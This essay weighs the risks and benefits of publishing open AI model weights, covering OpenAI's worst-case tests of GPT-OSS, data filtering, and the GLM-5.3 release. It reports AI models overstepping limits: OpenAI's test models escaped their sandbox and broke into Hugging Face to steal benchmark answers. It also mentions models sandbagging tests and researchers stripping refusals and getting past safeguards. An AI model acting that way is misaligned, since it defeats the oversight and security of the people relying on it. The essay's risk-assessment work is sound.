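The releases may still have been worthwhile even though their added risks compound. Suppose expected harm starts at 10 units a year and each release raises it by 5%. The first release adds 0.5 units, the tenth adds about 0.8, and all ten together add 6.3. If each model also brings a benefit of 1 unit a year, the total benefit exceeds the added harm. If each brings only 0.6, the fifth release and every later one do more harm than good, but they still pass the 5% test because it ignores benefits. Benefits also need to be measured against a baseline, counting only what a new model adds to the models people already have.

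One way to address this is to measure every release against the same baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. It found that developers do not consistently specify which they use. In the example above, a limit of 20% above a fixed baseline would allow the first three releases, which together raise the risk by about 16%, but not the fourth, which would bring the total increase to about 22%.

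This rule favors whoever publishes first, because it bars the fourth developer from releasing a model that adds no more than 5%, even though the first developer was allowed to release one. Refusing the fourth release also does not reduce the risk from the three models already public. As attackers and defenders both come to rely on AI, it will get harder to estimate what would have happened without it.

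A cumulative limit could instead trigger other measures. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the overall trend in capabilities has changed the threshold for release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* recommends that developers be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. If the total risk were high but the next model would add almost none, screening orders for synthetic DNA would probably do more good than blocking the release. Blocking a release makes most sense when both the total and the added risk are high, so a regulator needs both figures.

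### OpenAI's worst-case test

How reliably a model refuses unsafe requests, which developers of open models had often reported, is a poor guide to its danger after release because anyone can remove the refusals. Before releasing GPT-OSS in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI modified the larger of the two GPT-OSS models to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then tested the results.

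The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialised data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. This attacker could modify GPT-OSS substantially but could not build an equivalent model from scratch. The researchers trained GPT-OSS to comply with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without making it less capable. They also trained one version to do biology tasks with a web browser and another to solve hacking puzzles.

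For comparison they used three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They also used o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of capability. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by evading its safeguards. Of the baselines in the table above, this is the most favourable to release.

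OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also compares the models with human experts. The biology results were mixed:

| What the test measured | Expert scores | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Modified GPT-OSS scored higher |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | All models scored between the two |
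| Fixing errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert, 54% for a stronger standard | All models scored below both |
| Fixing errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong individual | All models scored lower |

The modified GPT-OSS model scored below o3 on three of the four tests and one point above it on practical knowledge. In the model card, which used the final release version, o3 came first on that test as well. In separate tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the modified model was on average about level with o3 and roughly three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's model with a web browser.

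OpenAI at first compared GPT-OSS mainly with DeepSeek's model. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the study, and OpenAI found them competitive with the modified GPT-OSS. Because other companies had published these weights first, the marginal risk of GPT-OSS fell, although the model itself was no safer. SecureBio finished its analysis too early to include either new model.

The comparison was also biased against GPT-OSS. Wallace and colleagues did not modify the rival open models in the same way, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become.

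The modified model scored below o3 on every hacking test. None of the models completed an attack on a simulated network without hints from the researchers. Much of the difficulty came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches, which extra training on hacking did little to fix.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase biological risk but would not significantly advance what open models could do. They wrote that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. They also warned that developers should consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could make open models dangerous even if no single release added much risk.

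OpenAI asked outside experts to review the method. One was METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. According to METR (2025), OpenAI wanted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It later judged that OpenAI had carried out all six except the one to publish clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

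### What the study would prove under each default

Under a presumption of openness, the study easily supports publication, because it made a serious attempt to find danger and found the model roughly as capable as others that anyone could already download. Critics could use the study only to argue that open models as a whole were becoming dangerous, which would not justify restricting this one.

Under the precautionary position, the study is useful but insufficient. OpenAI set the limit itself and kept it private, so outsiders cannot check how far below it the model was. Much of the evidence only compares GPT-OSS with other models. Raman and colleagues also suggest a stricter limit for open models, perhaps halfway to expert skill. GPT-OSS would exceed that limit, because it beat a strong individual expert on practical knowledge.

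OpenAI could reply that an attacker needs several skills, so weakness in one might be enough to prevent an attack. The conclusion that the model was not dangerous depended heavily on its poor performance at fixing laboratory procedures. METR considered the test on published procedures especially important because o3, which was already close to the High level, had beaten the expert scores on the other three biology tests OpenAI used at the time. The model's poor performance at this skill is reasonable evidence of safety as long as attackers cannot get the skill from a person or another model.

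Under Amodei's rule that testing should decide, the same results could justify either choice until someone sets a limit.

### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

A developer could also offer evidence that the model never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about biology that could help with weapons. A keyword search flagged suspicious documents. In one version, a small AI classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents and put back those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

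The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered models on questions about biology relevant to weapons, and about as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. A regulator could use a figure like this to estimate roughly how much work an attacker would need to do.

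But these models had only 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have, and the researchers did not try to match the best models of that size. Users can still supply the missing information, for instance through a search tool, and none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who both did this and retrained the model.

OpenAI's experience was less encouraging. It filtered hazardous material from GPT-OSS's training data and roughly halved the amount drawn from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-OSS was still about as good at biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction. A developer's statement that it filtered the data is therefore weak evidence of safety unless tests show that the filtering worked.

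Casper, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed these and other results in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) and concluded that filtering seems to work better when developers remove material on an entire field of science or engineering than when they target a niche topic. They could not compare methods precisely, partly because developers often do not disclose how much data they removed. Nobody yet knows whether larger models need more filtering, or whether they can work out dangerous knowledge from harmless material.

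They also left open whether filtering can limit hacking ability, since attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. A lower score on a hacking test would not settle this alone. In an invented example, a developer's previous model scores 30% on such a test, and its new model scores 90% without filtering and 80% with it. The filtered model keeps five-sixths of the improvement, which suggests that most of it came from skills that filtering left in place, such as general programming ability. The scores also do not show how easily someone could train the lost ability back into the model.

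For now, filtering looks more promising as evidence of safety in biology, where an attacker needs specialised facts, than in hacking. In both fields, a developer should test the filtered model after seriously trying to restore what the filtering removed.

### What a passed test leaves open

A worst-case test shows what one team managed to get out of a model, which is a minimum because another team might do better. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple software tools and a small amount of training data, and they acknowledged that restoring the filtered documents might have improved the results. Tse and colleagues say such tests give a tighter upper bound on what an attacker could do than ordinary testing, but the result is an upper bound only if no attacker has more skill, money or time than the testers.

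That assumption can fail even if no attacker is richer than expected. METR noted that OpenAI's study did not cover the case of a biology start-up retraining the model extensively for its own purposes and publishing the result. An attacker could download that version and benefit from work far too expensive to do alone.

Tests also become outdated. The weights stay the same after publication, but people build better tools around them and computing gets cheaper. Wallace and colleagues estimated that GPT-OSS would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them. They thought that many attempts might be practical for a well-funded group searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. As computing gets cheaper, more people can afford that many attempts.

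A model might also detect that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. Training it to score as highly as possible on dangerous tasks probably makes this harder, but testers cannot be sure they have found every dangerous ability.

Even a perfect measure of a model's capability would not show how much harm the model would cause. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk from a given kind of attack by combining the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does. They start with attackers who make little or no use of AI, then estimate how a model would change each factor.

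Suppose 20 groups each attempt an attack once every ten years and succeed 1% of the time. That averages 0.02 successful attacks a year. A model that tripled the chance of success would raise the average to 0.06. If it also encouraged five times as many groups to try, the average would be 0.3. A laboratory test might detect the higher chance of success, but not the increase in the number of groups trying.

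Murray and colleagues rely on expert judgment where data is scarce, and run simulations to show how uncertain the final estimate is. This method makes it easier to see where people disagree, but does not make the experts' guesses more accurate. A developer could use it to explain why it thinks a risk is low, though probably not to prove that the risk is below 1 in 100,000.

### What anyone can prove in advance

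*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help state programmes with moderate resources develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that clearly ruling out the next level of capability might soon be difficult or impossible.

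Krueger's claim is convincing for models near a dangerous level, but too strong for weak ones. If a model still fails at basic steps of an attack after a skilled team has spent months modifying it, that is good evidence that it could not carry out the whole attack by itself. Its developer could meet a reasonable burden of proof, but the developer of a model that matches experts on some dangerous tasks and fails at others probably could not.

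Critics have an easier claim to prove than developers do, but less access to the evidence. A single well-run trial in which amateurs succeed with a model's help can show that the model has a dangerous capability, although critics would still have to argue that real attackers would use it. But before release, only the developer and the people it chooses can modify and test the weights. Under a presumption of openness, outside critics therefore cannot meet their burden of proof before release unless the developer cooperates or the law requires it to give independent testers access.

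Developers and critics would also agree more easily on what a result meant if testers specified the attacker in advance, much as medical researchers publish their plans before a trial. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* suggests specifying the attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A developer could then claim, for example, that five specialists with $3 million and three months failed to raise the model's score above a limit set beforehand. Outsiders could judge whether real attackers were likely to have more people, money or time, and a regulator could decide how soon the developer should repeat the test.

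## What the absence of recorded harm shows: the GLM-5.3 release

After a developer publishes a model's weights, a serious attack using them would add to the evidence from testing and suggest that the release was a mistake. If a long time passes without one, that would suggest the fears were exaggerated, but only if somebody would probably have noticed an attack. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is a good test case because several groups of testers found it unusually good at hacking, and anyone has been able to download it since about the end of August 2026.

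### A two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments.

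Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks, but the model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that cyber capability still "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, so the whole improvement came from later training. With a two-hour limit on each task, GLM-5.3 solved 105 of 869 tasks that involved exploiting a software flaw, while GLM-5.2 solved 29. A regulator who approved GLM-5.3 without close review, as a minor update to a public model, would have missed this improvement.

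*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasted Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the practice of OpenAI and Anthropic, which make organisations register before they can use the models that are best at hacking. It judged that the release "lent both sides credibility". Opponents of open weights could cite Z.ai's alarm, and supporters could cite its two weeks of testing with outside partners.

Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. But Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how anyone modified or used the model after release. It released the model anyway, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. The model card later showed 410,074 downloads in a month.

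### What the testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US standards agency NIST that tests AI models, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17. According to Blanco (2026), in the post *GLM-5.3* on the blog of the hosting company Donweb, CAISI called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date and put it about four months behind the leading American models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a somewhat longer gap, using an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI.

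Anthropic followed on September 29. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compared the model with Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview. All the tests took place in isolated environments. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, set out the main results:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Building a complete exploit (a working attack on a flaw) for known bugs in the Chrome browser | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
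| Taking full control of how open-source programs run, on 100 tasks | 4% | 6% |

The difference of six attempts in the browser test is small enough to be chance. Z.ai had reported a much higher score of 54.4 on the same benchmark because it gave credit for partial progress, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits. GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero on the 100 tasks, which Anthropic took as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold.

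Another trial came closer to a real attack. One researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a copy of a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maker.

Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests using simple methods, none of which worked on Claude models with safeguards. Blanco pointed out that the simulations measured whether the model agreed to help, not whether an attack would have succeeded. The 100% figure came from a modified copy of the weights that no longer refused requests. Outsiders cannot make such a copy of a Claude model, so that part of the comparison mostly reflects the difference between open and closed weights.

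Anthropic earns its money from closed models and benefits if customers and governments think open ones are reckless, but other testers support its main finding about capability. CAISI had already reached a similar view. In late October the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

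### Lambert's reply

Nathan Lambert replied to the alarm in an October 6 newsletter post, *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, which Blanco summarised. Lambert accepted that GLM-5.3 had by every measure reached the hacking ability that people associated with Mythos. But more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, and he saw little public evidence that anything had changed. He wrote that if Anthropic had published Mythos by accident, the world would apparently have been more or less fine, with more incidents but no sudden leap. He thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

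The lack of attacks matters more to his case now than it would have in April. He guessed then that a model like Mythos might have 8 trillion parameters, which would make it too expensive for most criminals to run. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at building exploits with only 753 billion parameters, so hardware costs are a smaller obstacle than he expected.

Lambert also argued that most of the publicly recorded attacks involving AI used closed models, not open ones. That would probably be true even if criminals preferred open models, because Anthropic and OpenAI can watch for misuse of their hosted models and report it, while nobody can monitor a model on a criminal's own machine this way.

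He admitted that he had a lot to learn about how cybersecurity works in practice, and said it would take years to get the real answer.

### What a quiet month proves

Suppose someone initially thought there was a 50% chance that GLM-5.3 was dangerous, meaning that its release would lead to serious attacks that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose also that a dangerous model had a 30% chance of producing a visible attack by October 6, and that a harmless one had a 2% chance of being mistakenly blamed for an attack by then. These figures are invented to make the reasoning easier to follow.

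In a hypothetical set of 200 such releases, 100 are dangerous and 100 are harmless. By October 6, a visible attack has come from 30 of the dangerous models and seems to have come from two of the harmless ones. Of the 168 other models, 70 are dangerous, so a month without a visible attack lowers the estimated probability of danger from 50% to about 42%.

If a dangerous model had a 90% chance of producing a visible attack by then, only 10 of the 108 models without one would be dangerous, and the estimate would fall to about 9%.

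| Chance of a visible attack by now if the model is dangerous | Estimate of danger after no visible attack |
|---|---|
| 6% | 49% |
| 30% | 42% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 90% | 9% |

A visible attack would have changed the estimate much more. In the original figures, 30 of the 32 models with an apparent attack are dangerous, so the estimate would have risen to about 94%.

The 2% figure may be too low. Criminals try new tools, and one of them might use GLM-5.3 in an attack that would have worked just as well with older software. If a harmless model had a 20% chance of being linked to such an attack, a month without a visible attack would lower the estimate only to 47%, and a visible attack would raise it only to 60%. Anyone who links an attack to GLM-5.3 will therefore still need to show that the model gave the attacker something other tools could not.

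The stakes determine whether a fall from 50% to 42% should change a decision. If the harm would be twice the benefit, the break-even probability is 50%, and the month without recorded harm is just enough to favour publishing a similar model. The break-even probability drops to 1% if the harm would be 100 times the benefit, and even an estimate of 9% is then far too high to favour publishing.

### Why an attack might stay hidden

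The public will learn of an attack made with GLM-5.3 only if an attacker has had time to prepare and carry it out, the victim discovers and discloses it, and investigators trace it to the model. If the chances of these are 75%, 80% and 50%, the chance of all three is 30%. If investigators could trace only a tenth of attacks, the chance would fall to 6%, and a month without reported attacks would be very weak evidence that the release was safe.

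Attribution is probably the weakest step in recording harm, because a finished exploit need not contain any sign of which model wrote it. Investigators do sometimes detect AI use. In the week Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, Axios reported. But recognising that an attack was automated is easier than identifying the model behind it.

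Reporting also takes time. According to ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face this summer during an episode that went on for many weeks before everyone involved understood it. Hugging Face has technical staff who work with AI every day, but a small manufacturer might take much longer to notice an intruder and might tell nobody.

A government could shorten this delay. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) suggested that Congress could require AI labs to report incidents after a series of failures in their testing. A similar duty for victims of AI-assisted attacks would bring more attacks to light, so future months without recorded harm would be better evidence that little harm had occurred.

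How long attackers need to prepare depends on their aims. Criminals looking for unpatched computers could have started within weeks. Blanco relayed Anthropic's findings that several developers posted copies of GLM-5.3 that didn't refuse requests within days of its release, and that one exploit for a publicly known flaw cost $20.40. A group that wanted to break into a bank or an electricity company, however, might spend months choosing a target and getting inside. The lack of attacks by early October is therefore better evidence against a sudden rise in ordinary attacks than against a few ambitious ones.

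How much a month without reported attacks shows also depends on how many attacks the release would have caused. If GLM-5.3 had led to 20 serious attacks, each with an independent 5% chance of becoming public, there would be a 64% chance of at least one becoming public. A month with no reported attacks would then lower a 50% estimate that the release was dangerous to about 26%. If it had led to a single attack with the same 5% chance, the estimate would fall only to 49%. The absence of reported attacks is therefore stronger evidence against predictions of many attacks than against predictions of one disaster. A month without a major cyberattack is hardly evidence at all about the risk of engineered pathogens.

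A longer quiet period would be stronger evidence. If each further period of five or six weeks brought the same 30% chance of a visible attack, four quiet periods would lower the estimate to about 21%. But this assumes that each period brings an independent chance of catching an attacker. If investigators can't recognise when GLM-5.3 has been used in an attack, ten quiet months are no stronger evidence than one. Attackers will also move on to stronger models, and after that a lack of attacks with GLM-5.3 will mean little.

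### When failed warnings count

Supporters of openness can also cite a longer record, including the alarms over GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 that Lambert recalled in Interconnects in April. The same reasoning applies to those warnings but leads to different conclusions about the two models.

OpenAI feared misuse of GPT-2, such as people producing large amounts of convincing fake text, but it published the full model later in 2019. Anyone could run GPT-2 cheaply, and the feared harm would have involved many people over a long time. If the model had been seriously dangerous, there was perhaps a 90% chance that someone would have shown it by now. No one has, so a starting estimate of 50% that it was seriously dangerous falls to about 9%, and it is fair to say that the warning was wrong.

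The fears around GPT-4 are harder to judge. Some concerned biological weapons, which few people try to make. Suppose a model that helped such people had only a 10% chance of leading to a visible attack within three years. Seeing no such attack in that time would lower a 50% estimate that the model helps to only about 48%. GPT-4 was also a closed model whose developer could watch for misuse, so its record is a poor guide to what people would have done with its weights. Developers have since published much stronger models, which makes the lack of a known attack somewhat more informative, but a rare harm could still take a long time to appear.

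Failed warnings are a reason to discount a new one, but not to ignore it. They count against it mainly by showing that the people who gave them are poor judges. Suppose a forecaster is equally likely to be a good judge, whose warnings come true half the time, or an alarmist, whose warnings come true 5% of the time. The forecaster's first warning has about a 28% chance of being right. After two clear failures, the forecaster is more likely to be an alarmist, and the chance that a third warning is right falls to about 15%. If only one of the earlier warnings clearly failed, the chance is about 21%.

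The discount should be smaller when the new warning comes from different people or relies on better evidence. The claim that GLM-5.3 can build exploits does not depend on Anthropic's judgment about the future, because CAISI and others also tested the model. The record is more relevant to the claim that criminals will use this ability to do serious damage, which those tests do not cover. Past forecasters may have overestimated how many criminals want to try new methods, or how much harm an attack does before someone stops it. If so, today's forecasters could easily be making the same mistake.

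The record of earlier releases is also weaker evidence about a new model that can do something the old ones could not. GPT-2 could not break into computer systems, so its harmless record has little bearing on a model that can. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that GLM-5.2 had raised new concerns among security researchers. If no disaster followed, that is some evidence about GLM-5.2, but even that model may be too different from GLM-5.3, which completed some of the 100 tasks in Anthropic's test, while GLM-5.2 completed none.

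Harm may also have been avoided because people acted on the warning. Before GLM-5.3 came out, Anthropic's partners had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. If developers fixed enough of them, the month without recorded harm may show that the head start worked, not that the ability was harmless. That explanation suggests that a few months' delay is enough protection, which supporters of openness could reasonably welcome. It would also be a reason to keep the delay, so it would not support publishing a model that was the first to reach a new level of hacking ability.

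Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors". They did not predict how many attacks would follow or by when, so a quiet period could not prove them wrong. Lambert's view is also hard to test. He expects more incidents but no sudden leap, so both he and his critics could claim to have been right if attacks rose moderately.

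### The same facts under each default

Under a presumption of openness, critics would have to show that GLM-5.3 is seriously dangerous, and so far they have shown only that it is capable. The signatories of July's industry letter wanted restrictions tied to demonstrated harms, and they could say that there were none. Ben Brooks would let a regulator act before an attack, but only on confident evidence. The calculation above does not provide that evidence, because its estimate of 42% depends on a starting assumption of even odds that nobody has justified. Developers could therefore release the next model of similar capability.

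Under the precautionary position, Z.ai had to show that the risk was low before it published the weights, so a month without recorded harm after the release could not meet that requirement. The benchmark scores it released mainly measured the model's capabilities. Two weeks with chosen partners might have revealed problems, but the concern was about other users. The lack of recorded attacks since the release does not show that the risk is below a fixed limit, particularly if most attacks would have stayed hidden.

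This is somewhat awkward for supporters of precaution. If Z.ai had followed their rule, there would be no month without recorded harm to argue about, and they could go on fearing models of this strength indefinitely. They need to decide whether evidence from a release they would have forbidden can count in favour of later ones, and ignoring it seems hard to justify. They might agree, for example, that a year without a serious attack, in a country where victims had to report such attacks, would be enough to allow other models no better at hacking than GLM-5.3. This would concede fairly little, since attackers already have GLM-5.3 and a similar model would add less danger than GLM-5.3 did.

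The intermediate rules give different results for GLM-5.3. Z.ai, which helped write one of the frameworks for staged release, restricted access first and published the weights last. It is unclear whether the two-week trial was sufficient, because misuse of the unguarded weights could begin only after it ended. NTIA's approach would leave GLM-5.3 available while officials looked for attacks. Scott Alexander's rule is to wait for the first serious harm, and none had been recorded by October 6.

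People on both sides could make the next quiet period more useful by writing down, before a release, how likely they think a visible attack is within a year. If the year passed without one, someone who had put the chance at 90% would have to become much less worried. Someone who had put it at 10% could stay worried, but should admit that waiting will not settle the argument and explain which tests or reporting rules would.

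## Which mistake costs more: wrongful release or wrongful withholding

Two people can agree on how likely a release is to end in disaster and still disagree about publishing the weights. In the break-even rule, p = B/H, they may differ about B, the benefit of the release, or H, the harm if the disaster happens. Safety tests and months without an incident mostly provide evidence about p, so they do little to settle disagreements about B or H.

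### The same probability, different costs

Suppose two people agree that release has a 2% chance of causing a harm of 1,000, so the expected harm is 20. One values openness at 10, mostly because it makes software cheaper. The other values it at 50 because she also counts independence from a handful of companies.

| Value of openness (B) | Break-even probability | Value of release at p = 2% |
|---|---|---|
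| 10 | 1% | −10 |
| 20 | 2% | 0 |
| 50 | 5% | +30 |

In the earlier example, informed estimates of p ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and the default decided the case because the break-even point fell within that range. If B rises from 10 to 50, no estimate is above the break-even point, so the default no longer affects the decision. Cutting H from 1,000 to 200 while B stays at 10 has the same effect.

These two people already agree about the model, so testing it further would not settle their disagreement. They need evidence about benefits, which few people collect. Anthropic's worldwide shutdown of Mythos and Fable in June 2026 was one chance to collect some. A careful count of what customers lost, and of how many moved to open models, would help estimate the value of having a model that no supplier can switch off.

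### Whether a developer can undo withholding

A developer can reverse a decision to withhold a model but cannot recall published weights, so advocates of caution often call withholding the safer mistake. Users still permanently lose the benefit the model would have provided during the delay. Suppose a model would provide a total benefit of 10, spread evenly over 20 months, before something better replaced it. A six-month delay loses 3 of that benefit. If the chance of a harm of 1,000 is 0.1%, the expected harm from immediate release is only 1, so the delay loses more than it prevents even if it removes the danger completely. At 2%, the expected harm is 20, and the delay is worthwhile if it removes more than 15% of the danger.

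Repeated temporary restrictions can also create the permanent gap that Brooks objects to. If the weights of every new model come out six months late, people who rely on open models are always six months behind.

### Power and dependence

Some losses from withholding might last much longer than the delay. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argued in June 2026 that gated releases and export controls were concentrating control over AI in a few companies and US agencies. It gave two examples from a single week. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, it redirected requests that looked like distillation attempts to a weaker model without telling the user. Researchers protested, and two days later Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. On June 12 Amazon warned White House officials of a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government imposed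 the controls that led Anthropic to switch both models off.

In the first case a supplier secretly gave some customers a worse product, and in the second a government cut off customers who had done nothing wrong. Neither could happen to someone running downloaded weights on their own machine. But these cases are better evidence that customers are dependent than that their losses are permanent, since Anthropic corrected the hidden switch within days and Fable later became available again. The Stimson Center grants that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

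Open weights do not reliably spread power. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay from February 2026, supports open models as a check on powerful companies, but also argues that authoritarian governments already use models such as DeepSeek and Kimi for surveillance. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei wrote that his main worry was an authoritarian government building the most powerful AI. He thought the most dangerous model might be one that such a government trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services. Publishing other models would do little to prevent that.

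The break-even rule can account for the risk that withholding causes a lasting concentration of power. If q is the probability of that outcome and L is the resulting loss, release is better when B + qL exceeds pH. With B = 10, L = 1,000 and q = 1%, B + qL is 20, and the break-even value of p doubles from 1% to 2%.

Withholding a single model is unlikely to add a whole percentage point to the chance that a few companies gain lasting control, but a law that withheld every capable model for years might. This risk therefore matters much more to a government choosing a rule for everyone than to a developer deciding about one model. It also strengthens Sunstein's objection that caution creates risks of its own, because the cautious rule could also lead to something irreversible.

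### What happened at Hugging Face

Withholding might also leave defenders without tools they need, and in July 2026 supporters of openness thought they had a clear example. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that a system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. A malicious dataset exploited two flaws to run code on one machine. The agents then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

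Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged the break-in. Staff then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. They instead ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which kept the credentials in the logs on the company's servers, and did in hours what would usually take days.

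On July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attackers were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype. The company had been testing them on a hacking benchmark with their refusals reduced and its usual filters off. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions, and broke in to get them.

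In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) wrote that guardrails had kept closed models from helping the defence, while an open model had helped. He called this a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier and so increasing safety.

Ng has the main facts right, but they don't fully support his conclusion. GLM-5.2 helped with the investigation, but Hugging Face did not name the model that flagged the attack. OpenAI had deliberately weakened the attacking models' safeguards, so the attack does not show how a closed model behaves with its normal safeguards. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

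A closed developer can solve part of the problem by giving known defenders a less restricted model. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to such a programme after the attack, and in November it introduced a closed model for security teams, described in its *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Such access would not help a company that cannot send its secrets to a supplier, or one that has not obtained it before an attack begins.

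GLM-5.2 was also already public. The incident is good evidence that defenders benefit from having a capable open model, but the benefit of publishing a stronger one is only its improvement over GLM-5.2. If GLM-5.2 could do the job in hours, a better model might have saved a few more hours.

### Attack and defence in cybersecurity

Joshua Saxe, who led AI security work at Meta before co-founding a security company, told ChinaTalk that AI had so far been more useful for defence than for attack. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) gave three reasons: defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software with AI before they release it.

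Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mozilla credits both more capable models and better techniques for using them. But Anthropic had kept the weights of Mythos Preview closed, so this is evidence for giving defenders access to strong models, which does not always require publishing the weights. Open models have contributed too. Axios reported Z.ai's claim that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity.

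A fix protects only the people who install it, and it can show attackers where the flaw was. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, the model built eight working exploits from them. An open model could do similar work by the end of October. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a study in which GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

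Organisations that update slowly therefore have the most to lose. Saxe contrasted companies such as Google with regional hospital networks, where one or two IT staff may handle security. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a similar disagreement between Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, and Henry Papadatos of the safety non-profit SaferAI. Delangue argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because hospitals cannot change their defences in a week, the time a ransomware gang needs to change tactics. Both could be right if a release makes browsers safer but hospitals less safe.

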